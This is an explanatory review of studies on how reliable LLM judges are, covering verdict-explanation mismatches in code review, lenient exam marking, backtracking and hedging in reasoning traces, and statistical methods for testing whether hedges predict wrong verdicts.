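Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short Python programs met a written requirement. They took more than 700 tasks from three public test sets (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs) and paired a correct program with a buggy one for each task, so they knew the right verdict. They asked only for yes or no in one prompt, added an explanation in another, and also asked for a corrected program in the longest. The verdict came first in all of them.

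To find mismatches, Jin and Chen had GPT-4o read each verdict with its explanation and label the pair, without assessing the code. A "contradiction" in their paper is a verdict mismatch.

| Judge | Mismatches | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | Rejected the program, with reasons in its favour (93%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | Accepted the program, with reasons against it (88%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | Accepted the program, with reasons against it (73%) |
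| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | Accepted the program, with reasons against it (72%) |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's mismatches were more evenly split. The paper reports counts but no overall rates. Each judge gave more than 2,800 verdicts under the two prompts that asked for explanations, so if the checker read them all, about 2% of GPT-4o's verdicts and 5% to 6% of Mistral's were mismatches.

Asking for a corrected program did not reliably reduce the number of explanations that the checker labelled contradictory or unclear. For GPT-4o, the number rose from 24 to 39 across the three test sets. On MBPP, it rose from 60 to 89 for Claude but fell from 141 to 97 for Gemini.

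A judge can make many errors even when its explanations rarely contradict its verdicts. Under the longest prompt, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 451 correct programs from MBPP, but the checker labelled only 17 of its explanations on that test set contradictory or unclear. Even if all 17 came with wrong rejections, the check would have found fewer than 4% of the wrong rejections. In nearly all the others, GPT-4o must have given reasons that matched its wrong verdict. Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 wrong rejections across all five judges. In 48.2%, the main reason was a supposed flaw in the program's logic, often without an example of an input that would fail. In another 14.1%, it was a requirement that the task had never stated.

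Jin and Chen did not report whether mismatched verdicts were wrong more often than other verdicts. They also did not report any human check of GPT-4o's labels, though GPT-4o was one of the five judges. The judges' error rates do suggest that whether to believe the verdict or the reasons depends on the judge. When asked for a verdict and an explanation, GPT-4o rejected all the buggy MBPP programs and 74.1% of the correct ones, so about 43% of its rejections were wrong. If GPT-4o rejects a program but gives reasons in its favour, the reasons may well be right. Gemini accepted 11.1% of the buggy programs and 64.9% of the correct ones, so only about 15% of its acceptances were wrong. If Gemini accepts a program but criticises it, the criticism is a weaker reason to overturn the verdict, especially as these models so often found faults that did not exist.

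An operator can check a judge's verdict on code by running the code. When a judge rejected a program and supplied a corrected one, Jin and Chen ran both on tests. If both passed and behaved alike, or if only the original passed, they changed the verdict to "yes". In this experiment, the share of correct MBPP programs that GPT-4o rejected fell from 88.7% to 40.0%, while the share of buggy ones it accepted rose only from 0% to 0.4%. Most judging tasks have no such test, but this result shows how much an operator can gain from evidence outside the judge's text.

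Right verdicts can also come with partly wrong reasons. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy HumanEval program, its explanation described the right symptom, such as incorrect output, in 98.2% of cases but identified the right type of bug in only 59.1%. One program was meant to count the digits of a number, but its loop stopped at 12 instead of 0. The explanation was right that the loop stopped too early but described the bug as missing logic rather than a wrong value. A mistake in the reasons is therefore poor evidence against the verdict if the rest of the reasons still support it.

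### Scores that are too high for the faults named

A judge that gives scores can identify a serious mistake and then deduct too little for it. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on marking 224 mathematics exam answers by high-school students. The models had to work through each answer against a marking scheme before scoring it, and the researchers compared their scores with experts' scores.

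In one answer, the student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*. Gemini 3 Pro called this a "Major Error" but gave the answer 11 out of 14, while the expert gave it 2. Gemini gave full credit for two calculations it treated as independent of the mistake, and partial credit for later steps that followed logically from the wrong function. It also noted that the wrong function had the same minimum as the right one only by coincidence.

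Another student had to show that a sequence was geometric, meaning that each term is a fixed multiple of the one before, and then find a sum. Gemini flagged that the student had not proved the pattern for every term and had left the first term out of the sum. It took off one mark for the missing proof and three for the faulty sum, and gave 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

Either check could miss these. Gemini explained why it gave the credit, and in the second answer its part marks of 6 and 4 add up to 10, so a checker could reasonably call both verdicts consistent. A blinded reader might predict a low score from the words "Major Error", or a high one from the later explanation of the credit. Mao and colleagues conclude that the judge had less trouble finding errors than applying the experts' scoring policy. A more suitable check would have the judge list each fault with the marks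 it deducted, and then compare the deductions with the marking scheme.

Mao and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often a judge names the key error and still gives too many marks. But Gemini's score differed from the expert's by at least two points on 28.7% of the answers, and the researchers attributed 26 of the 64 such cases they reviewed to disagreement about how heavily to penalise a mistake. When a second human marker regraded 50 answers, the new scores always differed from the originals by less than two points.

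### Backtracking in right and wrong traces

The evidence on reversals comes from models answering questions, mostly in mathematics, not from judges. Hassid and colleagues had four reasoning models answer each question 20 times, then ran their keyword search on the reasoning traces. For every model, correct traces averaged fewer matches than incorrect ones. On competition mathematics, R1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on traces from the larger DeepSeek-R1, averaged 95 matches in correct traces and 352 in incorrect ones.

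Incorrect traces are usually longer, so they would tend to contain more matches anyway. But R1-32B's incorrect traces also had more matches for their length, about one per 63 tokens, compared with one per 117 in correct traces. On mathematics, R1-670B, a full-size version of DeepSeek-R1, had more matches in incorrect traces (323) than in correct ones (188), but the incorrect traces had fewer for their length, with one per 102 tokens compared with one per 92 in correct traces. When Hassid and colleagues compared traces of similar length, the correct ones had fewer matches in every case except R1-670B on mathematics.

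The list includes "but", "however" and "not sure", so these figures count ordinary contrasts and hedges along with reversals. The problem would be worse with a judge that compares two answers, because such a judge has to write "but" whenever the answers have different strengths.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, examined the timing of revisions more closely. They generated 6,000 traces with the model Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 problems from the American competition AIME. The same model, with its reasoning mode off, then gave every line a backtracking score, low for a mild recheck and high for abandoning a line of argument. The researchers defined a burst as at least two backtracks with no more than 500 words between one and the next.

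The table gives their results for the 2024 problems, counting only backtracks that scored at least 50 or 60. Ranges cover the two cut-offs.

| Measure | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with at least one backtrack | 77–80% | 98–99% |
| Median position of the first backtrack | About 2,500 words | About 3,500 words |
| Lines in the last twentieth that were backtracks | 1.6–1.7% | 9.5–9.9% |
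| Average number of bursts | 1.2 | 3.9–4.0 |

A single backtrack is weak evidence of a wrong answer, since most correct traces contain at least one. Qwen3-8B answered 73.2% of these attempts correctly. Combining that with the first row of the table gives an accuracy of about 68% for traces with at least one backtrack and about 97% for those with none. Late and repeated backtracks distinguish wrong traces from correct ones better. In one trace, the model concluded that an equation had no solution, noticed that this conflicted with a theorem guaranteeing one, and wrote "Wait, wait, maybe my error is in the initial steps". Four lines in a row counted as backtracks. The model's final answer was 134, but the correct answer was 110.

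Some of the gap probably reflects problem difficulty, because these averages combine easy problems with hard ones. The backtracking scores also come from a model rather than people. The pattern recurred in 11 other combinations of model and question set, but it was weaker on multiple-choice science questions, where Qwen3-8B averaged 0.66 bursts in correct traces and 0.89 in wrong ones.

On the 2024 problems, filtering traces by length worked better than filtering them by bursts. Wrong traces had a median length of 14,898 words, compared with 5,752 for correct ones. Discarding every trace over 10,000 words removed 38.6% of them and raised accuracy among the rest to 82.9%, while a filter based on bursts removed 47.4% and reached only 77.8%. Length does not explain the whole difference between wrong and correct traces, because wrong ones still had more backtracks at the same relative position.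 But an operator should check whether trace length alone identifies a judge's errors before building a detector for bursts.

### Revisions before and after the answer settles

Text that looks like a change of mind may have no effect on the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They stopped each reasoning trace after every sentence, made the model answer at once, and recorded the answer and its probability. They used three open models on questions in mathematics, logic and science, and kept only traces in which reasoning had clearly improved the answer.

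The model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which the researchers call the commitment boundary, and stayed high afterward. On average, the boundary came 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma 4's traces, depending on the question set, and 43% to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's. Before the boundary, the models sometimes settled on one answer with high confidence and then moved to another, so some revisions were real. After it, they often kept hedging and rechecking, but the answer hardly changed.

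Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME problems. The model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs when they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers in it, and in 95% when they kept the whole trace and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary. A phrase such as "wait, let me check" may therefore mark a real change of answer or come long after the answer has settled, and counting the phrase doesn't distinguish the two cases.

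Anyone whose judge is an open model can run a short version of this test by cutting the trace just before and just after a reversal and forcing a verdict each time. If the two verdicts match, the reversal did not change the judge's choice at that point. The researchers acknowledge that forcing an answer may produce a commitment the model would not otherwise have made.

### When a reversal is a repair

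Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, found that revision was associated with higher accuracy. They studied Huginn-0125, a small model that reasons without writing anything. It passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, and the researchers read its preferred answer after each pass. They counted a backtrack when one answer led for at least three passes and a different one later led for at least three and became the final answer.

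The model backtracked in 32% of cases on 260 four-choice questions. For example, when asked what starfish are, it first favoured "fish" and then moved to "echinoderm". In 72% of backtracks, it abandoned the wrong option that was closest in meaning to the question. Cases with a backtrack had "34% higher accuracy" than the others, but the paper doesn't specify whether this difference is relative or in percentage points. A relative difference fits better. The new answer was correct in 52% of backtracks, so a gap of 34 points would put the other cases at 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

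This result transfers only weakly to a judge that writes out its reasons. Cui and Ye identified a backtrack by a change in the model's leading answer, so every backtrack altered the outcome, whereas a judge may write "wait" without changing its verdict. Their model was also small, and its first choice was often a superficial match, which left room for improvement. If a judge is usually right at first, changing its verdict is more likely to replace a right one with a wrong one. The questions were also short and synthetic, with four options, unlike an essay or a pair of long answers. The study does show that a change of answer is not in itself a sign of failure.

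A reversal in a judge's trace is probably a correction if it comes early, happens once, and fixes a specific error. Suppose a judge marks a bar exam essay down for failing to cite Section 1023/1, then finds the citation in the last paragraph, withdraws the objection and restores the marks. The operator can confirm the correction by checking the essay. If the judge withdraws the objection but doesn't restore the marks, the verdict no longer matches the reasoning.

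A reversal is more likely to be a warning if it comes late, belongs to a burst, or returns to a position the judge has already rejected. A judge that prefers B, then A, then B again near the end of its trace has not found a deciding reason, and it might well choose differently if the operator ran it again. The results on timing and bursts support the first two signs, though only for models solving problems. It is sensible to record whether the judge gives a specific reason and whether it returns to a rejected position, but none of these studies tested either on judges. The reversal in the table at the start of this section resembles a repair in that it happens only once, and it removes the mismatch with verdict A. But the judge never explains why its earlier view was mistaken, so an operator should still check the date.

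## Testing whether a signal predicts wrong verdicts

To learn whether hedges or reversals predict wrong verdicts, an operator has to check several hundred verdicts and compare how often each appears in the wrong ones and in the right ones. The verdicts should be a random sample of the judge's ordinary work, because checking only the hedged ones would not show how many of the others are wrong.

### Where the reference labels come from

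A reference label is the verdict that the judge should have given. The most dependable labels come from tasks whose answers a program can check, such as code with tests or mathematics with a known result. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues recommend such tasks in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) because the label doesn't depend on the choice of marking method. But a judge may hedge differently about code than about essays, so the test items should resemble the work the judge will do.

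For essays and most comparisons, people have to supply the labels. Several qualified people should label each item separately, without seeing the judge's verdict or reasons. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) had three people rate a sample of work for each task without seeing the model judge's scores, and reported their agreement with each other alongside their agreement with the judge. Agreement between people provides a baseline for the judge. If two experts agree on 80% of items, a judge that agrees with one of them on 80% does about as well as another expert would.

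For scores, the operator also needs a rule for what counts as wrong, such as a difference of two points from the expert's mark. The operator should set this rule before looking at the hedges, because it is easy to find a cut-off afterwards that makes the hedges look useful.

A second language model could supply labels far more cheaply, and researchers often rely on automated labelling. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on measuring uncertainty in generated text, published from 2020 to early 2026 in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language research. Of these, 61 (91%) used an automated method to determine which outputs were correct, usually another model or a comparison of words with a reference answer. Only 14 of those 61 papers (23%) checked the method against human judgements. Much of this research concerns question answering rather than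 judging, but anyone who uses it to predict whether a judge's hedges signal wrong verdicts should check how each study's outputs were labelled as wrong.

The check can be small. Ilia and Aziz found that 100 human-labeled responses for each combination of model and question set were enough to tell good automated methods from bad ones, at least on short factual questions.

### When experts disagree

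Some items have no single right verdict, like the bar exam essay that divided its two examiners. If five experts split three to two on an item, a verdict that agrees with the two is wrong by the majority label. A hedge may be appropriate in such a case. But if the judge hedges on contested items and nearly half its verdicts on them disagree with the majority label, hedging will appear to predict error.

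Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, suggest asking people to select every rating they consider reasonable instead of forcing them to choose only one. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, a judge selected by its agreement with forced choices could perform up to 31% worse than one selected with the fuller ratings. An operator can use the same kind of labels to test whether hedging predicts wrong verdicts, counting a verdict as wrong only if it falls outside the ratings the experts considered reasonable.

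Experts also make mistakes, and Guerdan and colleagues model lapses of attention separately from real differences of interpretation. Having each expert relabel a few items a week later helps to tell the two apart, because an expert should be more likely to repeat a considered judgment than a careless mistake.

Another option is to score the judge on how well it predicts the experts' split. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, defines error this way, so when experts disagree, the judge is wrong only if it mispredicts how they divide. He tested a GPT-5.6 model on 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each pair by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The model's predictions of how the labels would divide were off by about three times as much as chance variation among the annotators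 would explain, even though its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100.

Few operators can pay for 100 labels per item. With three to five, an operator can reasonably run the main test on items where the experts agree, and separately check whether the judge hedges more as expert disagreement grows. The operator should report how many items fell into each group, because a result from the agreed items alone may cover only easier items.

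### A worked example with 1,000 verdicts

Suppose an operator has 1,000 verdicts labeled right or wrong, of which 200 are wrong. The judge hedged in 25% of the wrong verdicts and 11% of the right ones. These figures are invented, though some published rates for question answering and mathematics resemble them.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50 | 88 | 138 |
| Not hedged | 150 | 712 | 862 |
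| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged verdicts that are wrong. If the operator flags every hedged verdict, precision is 50 out of 138, or 36%. Recall is the share of wrong verdicts that are flagged, here 50 out of 200, or 25%. Of the unflagged verdicts, 17% are also wrong. Reviewing 138 verdicts at random would turn up about 28 errors, so reviewing the hedged ones instead turns up about 22 more. Whether that gain matters depends on how much work the reviews take and how much harm missed errors do.

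Plain accuracy would be misleading here. Treating hedged verdicts as wrong and all others as right is correct 76.2% of the time, while assuming the judge is always right is correct 80% of the time but finds no errors.

AUROC compares pairs. Draw one wrong verdict and one right verdict at random. The chance that only the wrong one has a hedge is 0.25 × 0.89, or about 0.22. The chance that both have one or neither does is about 0.70, and these ties count half. The total is 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For a signal that is simply present or absent, the same result comes from a shorter formula:

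$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 0.5 + \frac{0.25 - 0.11}{2} = 0.57$$

With a hedging rate instead of a yes-or-no flag, there are fewer ties, and AUROC summarises every threshold the operator might choose.

The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four cells of the table into one number between −1 and 1, where 0 means no relation. Let $a$ be the flagged wrong verdicts, $b$ the flagged right ones, $c$ the missed wrong ones and $d$ the unflagged right ones. Then

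$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(b+d)(c+d)}}$$

In the example it is 0.16, a weak relation.

Now suppose the judge improves, or gets easier cases, so that only 4% of its verdicts are wrong, but it still hedges in the same proportions as before.

| | 20% wrong | 4% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged verdicts | 138 | 116 |
| Wrong verdicts among them | 50 | 10 |
| Precision | 36% | 9% |
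| Recall | 25% | 25% |
| Errors found by an equally large random review | 28 | 5 |
| Share of unflagged verdicts that are wrong | 17% | 3% |
| AUROC | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Recall and AUROC stay the same because they depend only on how often the judge hedges within the wrong group and within the right group. Precision falls to about 9% because there are now 24 right verdicts for every wrong one, so even a low rate of hedging among the right ones produces many false alarms. A person reviewing the flagged verdicts would still find about twice as many errors as in a random sample of the same size, but ten out of every eleven flagged verdicts would be right. Precision measured on a test with an artificially high share of errors, such as one with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, is therefore a poor guide to precision in ordinary use.

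A probability is well calibrated if, among all the verdicts given a 30% chance of being wrong, about 30% turn out to be wrong. The operator can assign a probability of error to hedged verdicts and another to the rest, here 36% and 17%. These are the error rates from the first batch, so they fit that batch exactly. In the second batch the true rates are 9% and 3%, so the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts, is about 16 percentage points. This is the expected calibration error, and it has grown from zero while AUROC has not changed. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports both kinds of measure, one for overconfidence and one for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A good AUROC is enough for ranking verdicts for review, but stating the chance that a verdict is wrong also requires calibration, which the operator has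 to redo when the judge's error rate changes.

### What labelling errors do to the result

If the person or program that supplies the labels makes random mistakes, the signal will look weaker than it is. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that when a fraction $p$ of labels is flipped at random, and right and wrong cases are equally common,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \mathrm{AUROC}\,(1 - 2p) + p$$

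With 10% of labels flipped, 0.90 becomes 0.82 and 0.57 becomes 0.56.

The loss is larger when wrong verdicts are rare, because most of the mislabelled cases then end up in the small "wrong" group. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) describes each observed group as a mixture of the true ones, which also applies here. If $\alpha$ is the share of verdicts labelled wrong that are really right, and $\beta$ is the share labelled right that are really wrong, the distance of AUROC from 0.5 is multiplied by $1 - \alpha - \beta$. If 10% of the labels are flipped in the batch with 40 wrong verdicts, the "wrong" group holds 36 wrong verdicts and 96 right ones, and the AUROC drops from 0.57 to 0.52. An operator could easily conclude that hedges carry no information, even though the labelling errors caused the drop.

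Labelling errors that depend on the signal are worse, because they can make an uninformative signal look predictive. Suppose the judge hedges in 11% of verdicts whether it is right or wrong, so the true AUROC is 0.5. Reviewers who can see the judge's reasons find the hedged ones unconvincing and mark 26 of the 88 hedged right verdicts as wrong. The measured AUROC rises to 0.57, the same as in the worked example. The people who label the items must therefore not see the reasons. The same applies to a model that supplies labels, since some judges penalised hedged answers heavily in the EMBER test.

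Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found a bias of this kind in question answering. Some automated marking methods compare words with a short reference answer and so favour short answers, and some measures of uncertainty rise with the length of the answer. This shared bias makes the marks and the uncertainty measures agree with each other more than either agrees with the truth. Under such marking, answer length alone was competitive with real measures of uncertainty as a warning score. It came last when language models did the marking, and their marks also agreed better with human labels on 450 answers. The researchers suggest that vocabulary and writing style could cause similar trouble where models express their uncertainty in words, though they did not test this.

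Automated labels can also distort the AUROC even when they agree well with human labels on average. On one set of trivia questions, Ilia and Aziz found that the best of seven uncertainty measures had an AUROC of 0.92 with human labels and about 0.81 on average with labels from the better automated methods. With another model's answers, the poorest labelling methods lowered the best measure's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.71 and raised the worst's from 0.67 to 0.96. Labelling methods with similar overall accuracy also ranked the seven measures differently, depending on which answers they mislabelled. An operator who uses automated labels should therefore compute the AUROC of the hedges on a sample with human labels, then on the same sample with automated labels, and compare the results.

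If no better labels are available, using several labelling models is safer than using one. Ielanskyi and colleagues computed AUROC separately against each model's labels and averaged the results. With a single labelling model, the standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04, more than half the 0.07 gap between the worked example and chance. Using four models roughly halved the standard deviation. The same paper also shows that choosing the labels freely can improve a measure's ranking. A measure based on the least likely token in an answer ranked in the top three 12.5% of the time against averaged labels, and 50% of the time when the researchers chose the labelling method that gave it the best result.

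### Other explanations for the same result

Even with perfect labels, an AUROC of 0.57 doesn't show that hedges add anything to what the operator already knows. The same 1,000 verdicts might divide like this:

| Items | Wrong verdicts with a hedge | Right verdicts with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hard items | 47 of 150 (31%) | 47 of 150 (31%) |
| 700 easy items | 3 of 50 (6%) | 41 of 650 (6%) |
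| All items | 50 of 200 (25%) | 88 of 800 (11%) |

Among hard items, and likewise among easy ones, the judge hedges equally often whether it is right or wrong. The difference between 25% and 11% arises entirely because the judge both hedges more and errs more on hard items. An operator who can recognise hard items would find more errors per verdict reviewed by checking those instead, since half of the verdicts on hard items are wrong, compared with 36% of the hedged ones. To make this comparison, the operator needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the verdicts under test, such as how often other judges fail on the item.

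Topic can have the same effect. A model judge grading law exams might write "may" more often and also make more mistakes on contract law than on criminal procedure.

Controlling for length is especially important if a single hedge is enough to flag a verdict, because longer rationales have more chances to contain one. If each sentence has a 5% chance of containing a hedge, a three-sentence rationale has a 14% chance of being flagged and a ten-sentence one has a 40% chance. If wrong verdicts tend to have longer rationales for any reason, the flag will seem to work. Using the hedging rate instead avoids most of this problem.

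The judge's choice of verdict may also explain a link between hedging and errors. When GPT-4o had to explain its verdicts on one of Jin and Chen's test sets, its only errors were rejections of correct programs. If such a judge hedged more when rejecting a program, hedges would appear to predict errors even if they added no information beyond the verdict itself. Comparing hedged rejections with unhedged ones tests whether they do.

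Pooling data from several judges, or several versions of a prompt, mixes differences in style with differences in accuracy. If a weak judge hedges constantly and a strong one rarely does, hedging will correlate with wrong verdicts in the pooled data, even if it doesn't predict them within either judge. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, faced this problem with ten reasoning models whose traces differed in style. They estimated each relationship within one model at a time, then looked for patterns that recurred across models.

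An operator can handle several of these factors together with a logistic regression. If $P$ is the probability that the verdict is wrong,

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{hedging} + \beta_2\,\text{difficulty} + \beta_3\,\text{length} + \dots$$

with further terms for topic and label. A value of $\beta_1$ near zero suggests that hedges add little to the other terms. Fitting the model with and without the hedging term, and comparing the two AUROCs on new items, puts the gain in practical units. It is worth reporting the raw result too. A trace may be long because the judge was struggling, and in that case adjusting for length removes part of what the hedges were detecting.

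### Comparing runs on the same item

A simpler design removes the differences between items by running the judge several times on one item, with the same prompt and answer order, at a setting that lets its output vary. The judge may reach the right verdict in some runs and the wrong one in others. Difficulty, topic and any hedges in the answers being judged are the same in every run, so they can't explain any extra hedging in the runs with wrong verdicts.

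The comparison takes every pair made up of one wrong run and one right run of the same item. A pair counts 1 if the wrong run has the higher hedging rate, a half if the rates are equal and 0 otherwise. The average over all pairs is

$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\sum_{i \in \text{wrong}_q}\sum_{j \in \text{right}_q}\left([h_i > h_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}[h_i = h_j]\right)$$

where $q$ is an item, $h$ is a run's hedging rate, each square bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 when it does not, and $N$ is the number of pairs. It reads like AUROC, with 0.5 as chance.

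Suppose that B is the right verdict in the earlier comparison of the two dates. In five runs, the judge chooses B three times, with hedging rates of 0, one third and one third, and A twice, with rates of one third and two thirds. Pairing each right run with each wrong run gives six pairs. The wrong run has more hedging in four pairs and ties in two. Counting each tie as half, $W$ is 5/6, or 0.83. One item proves nothing, but an average this high over a few hundred items would be good evidence that hedging predicts wrong verdicts.

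The measure adapts one from *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to confidence scores, not hedges. The paper illustrates the need for it with a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and whose confidence scores equal those rates. The scores are perfectly calibrated, and they have an AUROC of 0.95 if the two kinds of question are equally common. But they are useless for choosing between two answers to the same question, because both get the same score.

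In their experiments with nine models on mathematics and general reasoning, the best-calibrated method asked the model to rate its answer as 0 or 1. When comparing pairs of answers to the same question, it picked out the right one only 52.2% of the time. The best method on this test used the probability the model gave to the rating 1, and it reached 62.3%. A signal that works well across questions can therefore be only modestly useful for comparing answers to the same question, and an operator should expect the same of hedges.

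Feng, Kempe and colleagues used a related design to study length and rechecking in mathematics and science. They generated 16 traces per question. From each trace's measurement and correctness, they subtracted the averages for that question, which left only the differences between traces for the same question. They dropped questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. As a check, they fitted a statistical model that gave each question its own baseline chance of a correct answer, and the results closely matched those of the simpler analysis.

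Dropping those questions is unavoidable, but it means the test can only show whether hedges predict occasional mistakes, not consistent misunderstandings. If a judge misreads a marking rule and reaches the same wrong verdict in all 16 runs, that question contributes no pairs. To test whether hedges also predict errors like this, the operator has to compare different questions, using the controls described above.

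When there are only two verdicts, every wrong run of an item gives the opposite verdict from every right run. If the judge hedges more whenever its verdict is "no", its wrong runs will contain more hedges than its right runs on items where the right verdict is "yes", and fewer where it is "no". Computing $W$ separately for the two kinds of item and averaging the results largely cancels this effect. Runs can also differ in length, so calculating $W$ for length alone gives a useful comparison.

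### Splitting the data and allowing for repeats

The operator will usually want to try several word lists and thresholds. The operator has to choose among them using a training set and run the final test on other items. If an operator tries 200 phrases that have no relation to error, about ten will pass a 5% significance test by luck. A list of those ten would look predictive on the training items but fail on new ones. The threshold for a flag, the choice between nested and simple counts, and the choice to count per sentence or per word also have to be settled on the training set.

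The data must be split into training and test sets by item, so that all runs of an item are in the same set. If ten runs of the date comparison are spread across both sets, a program trained on some of them may learn that the number 1912 accompanies wrong verdicts. It could then predict the remaining runs correctly without having learned anything about hedging. For the same reason, both orders of a pair should stay together, as should essays that answer the same exam question.

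A shuffled control can reveal leaks. The operator randomly moves each item's full set of right and wrong labels to another item, then repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of words. Over several shuffles, AUROC on the test items should average about 0.5. A higher average means information is passing between the two sets of items. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) included a similar control, a second model trained on shuffled confidence targets.

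Repeated runs also make results look more precise than they are, since ten verdicts on one item contain less information than verdicts on ten items. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that models express, recommends analysing results by item and gives the standard correction, known as the design effect:

$$1 + \rho(n - 1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs per item and $\rho$ is how strongly the runs of one item resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). With 100 items, ten runs each and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 5.5, so 1,000 verdicts estimate an average such as the error rate about as precisely as 182 independent verdicts would.

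In the worked example, 1,000 verdicts on 1,000 different items would give AUROC a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 0.60. If the verdicts came from only 100 items and the same design effect applied, the interval would be about 0.50 to 0.64, which no longer excludes chance (0.50). The interval would also be about 0.50 to 0.64 with 1,000 different items but only 40 wrong verdicts, because the estimate of how often the judge hedges when wrong would be based on just those 40.

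For a real dataset, the easiest way to get an interval is to resample whole items. The program draws items at random with replacement until it has as many as the test set, keeps every run of each item, and recomputes AUROC or $W$. The interval is the middle 95% of the results after several thousand repetitions. To compare hedges with another signal, such as length, the program computes both on the same resampled items and records the difference. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, computes intervals that allow for repeated sampling, and cites a finding that such standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones.

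Intervals that account for repeats tend to be too narrow when there are few items, and *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum. For the comparison within items, only items with both right and wrong runs count towards that minimum, so testing an accurate judge may take several hundred items. Lail resampled the human labels but kept the items fixed, and notes that his intervals therefore do not apply to new items. Resampling the items accounts for new ones of the same kind, but an operator who moves a judge from contract law to criminal law needs a new test.

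## Hedging in the reasons models give for labelling text

The closest published test of hedges as a warning sign comes from the labelling of classroom talk. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four models label what teachers said in mathematics lessons and give a short reason for each label. They then trained programs to predict from the reason alone whether the label was right. The best program was correct 81.1% of the time. The paper reports that reasons for wrong labels were "five times more likely to rely on epistemic hedging". However, hedges may have contributed little to the program's accuracy, since it drew on a vocabulary of thousands of words.

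### How the study worked

The lessons came from TalkMoves, a collection of school transcripts in which trained mathematics educators had labelled each teacher utterance with one of six teaching moves or "None". Restating means repeating a student's words exactly, and Revoicing means rephrasing the student's idea. The other moves are Pressing for Accuracy, Pressing for Reasoning, Keeping Everyone Together, and Getting Students to Relate to Another's Ideas. The educators' agreement, corrected for chance, was above 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the reference labels should contain few errors.

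GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 received definitions of the moves, without examples, and instructions to give a concise explanation only when a move was present. The results are therefore short rationales, such as "The teacher repeats the student's response ('No') verbatim", rather than reasoning traces. The models produced 30,300 labels with reasons. The paper's abstract describes these as 30,300 utterances, but the sample had only 10,522 labelled teacher utterances, so each appears about three times on average.

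The models gave no reason when they chose the label "None", so the study can't detect moves that a model missed. Such misses were probably common. Vanacore and Kizilcec (2025) tested the same four models on the same 63 transcripts in *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?*, and the models' recall without examples was only 0.59 to 0.66.

To train the programs, Ahtisham and colleagues turned each reason into a list of numbers, one for each of up to 3,227 words. A word got a higher number if it was frequent in that reason and rare in the others. The most successful method was a random forest, which combined the predictions of 100 decision trees built from these numbers. None of the programs used word order, so the study provides no evidence on whether nested hedges are a stronger warning than single ones.

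### How well the reasons predicted errors

The researchers trained five kinds of program on 24,190 reasons and tested them on the other 6,110. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number, $2PR/(P+R)$.

| Program | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.807 | 0.854 | 0.830 | 81.1% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.764 | 0.867 | 0.812 | 78.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.783 | 0.832 | 0.807 | 78.5% |
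| Logistic regression | 0.806 | 0.797 | 0.802 | 78.7% |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.798 | 0.780 | 0.789 | 77.4% |

The paper is unclear about what the recall of 0.854 describes. The abstract presents it as success in finding wrong labels. The results section instead values it for reducing the risk of discarding valid moves, which would make it the share of right labels that the program recognised. The table does at least fix the size of the class in question. If $A$ is the accuracy, the class makes up this share of the test set:

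$$\pi = \frac{1-A}{(1-R) + R\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right)} = \frac{0.189}{0.146+0.204} \approx 0.54$$

The other rows also give 0.54. If the class is the wrong labels, the random forest found 85% of them. If the class is the right labels, the figures imply it found 76% of the wrong ones. Either way, about four in five of the labels it flagged were wrong.

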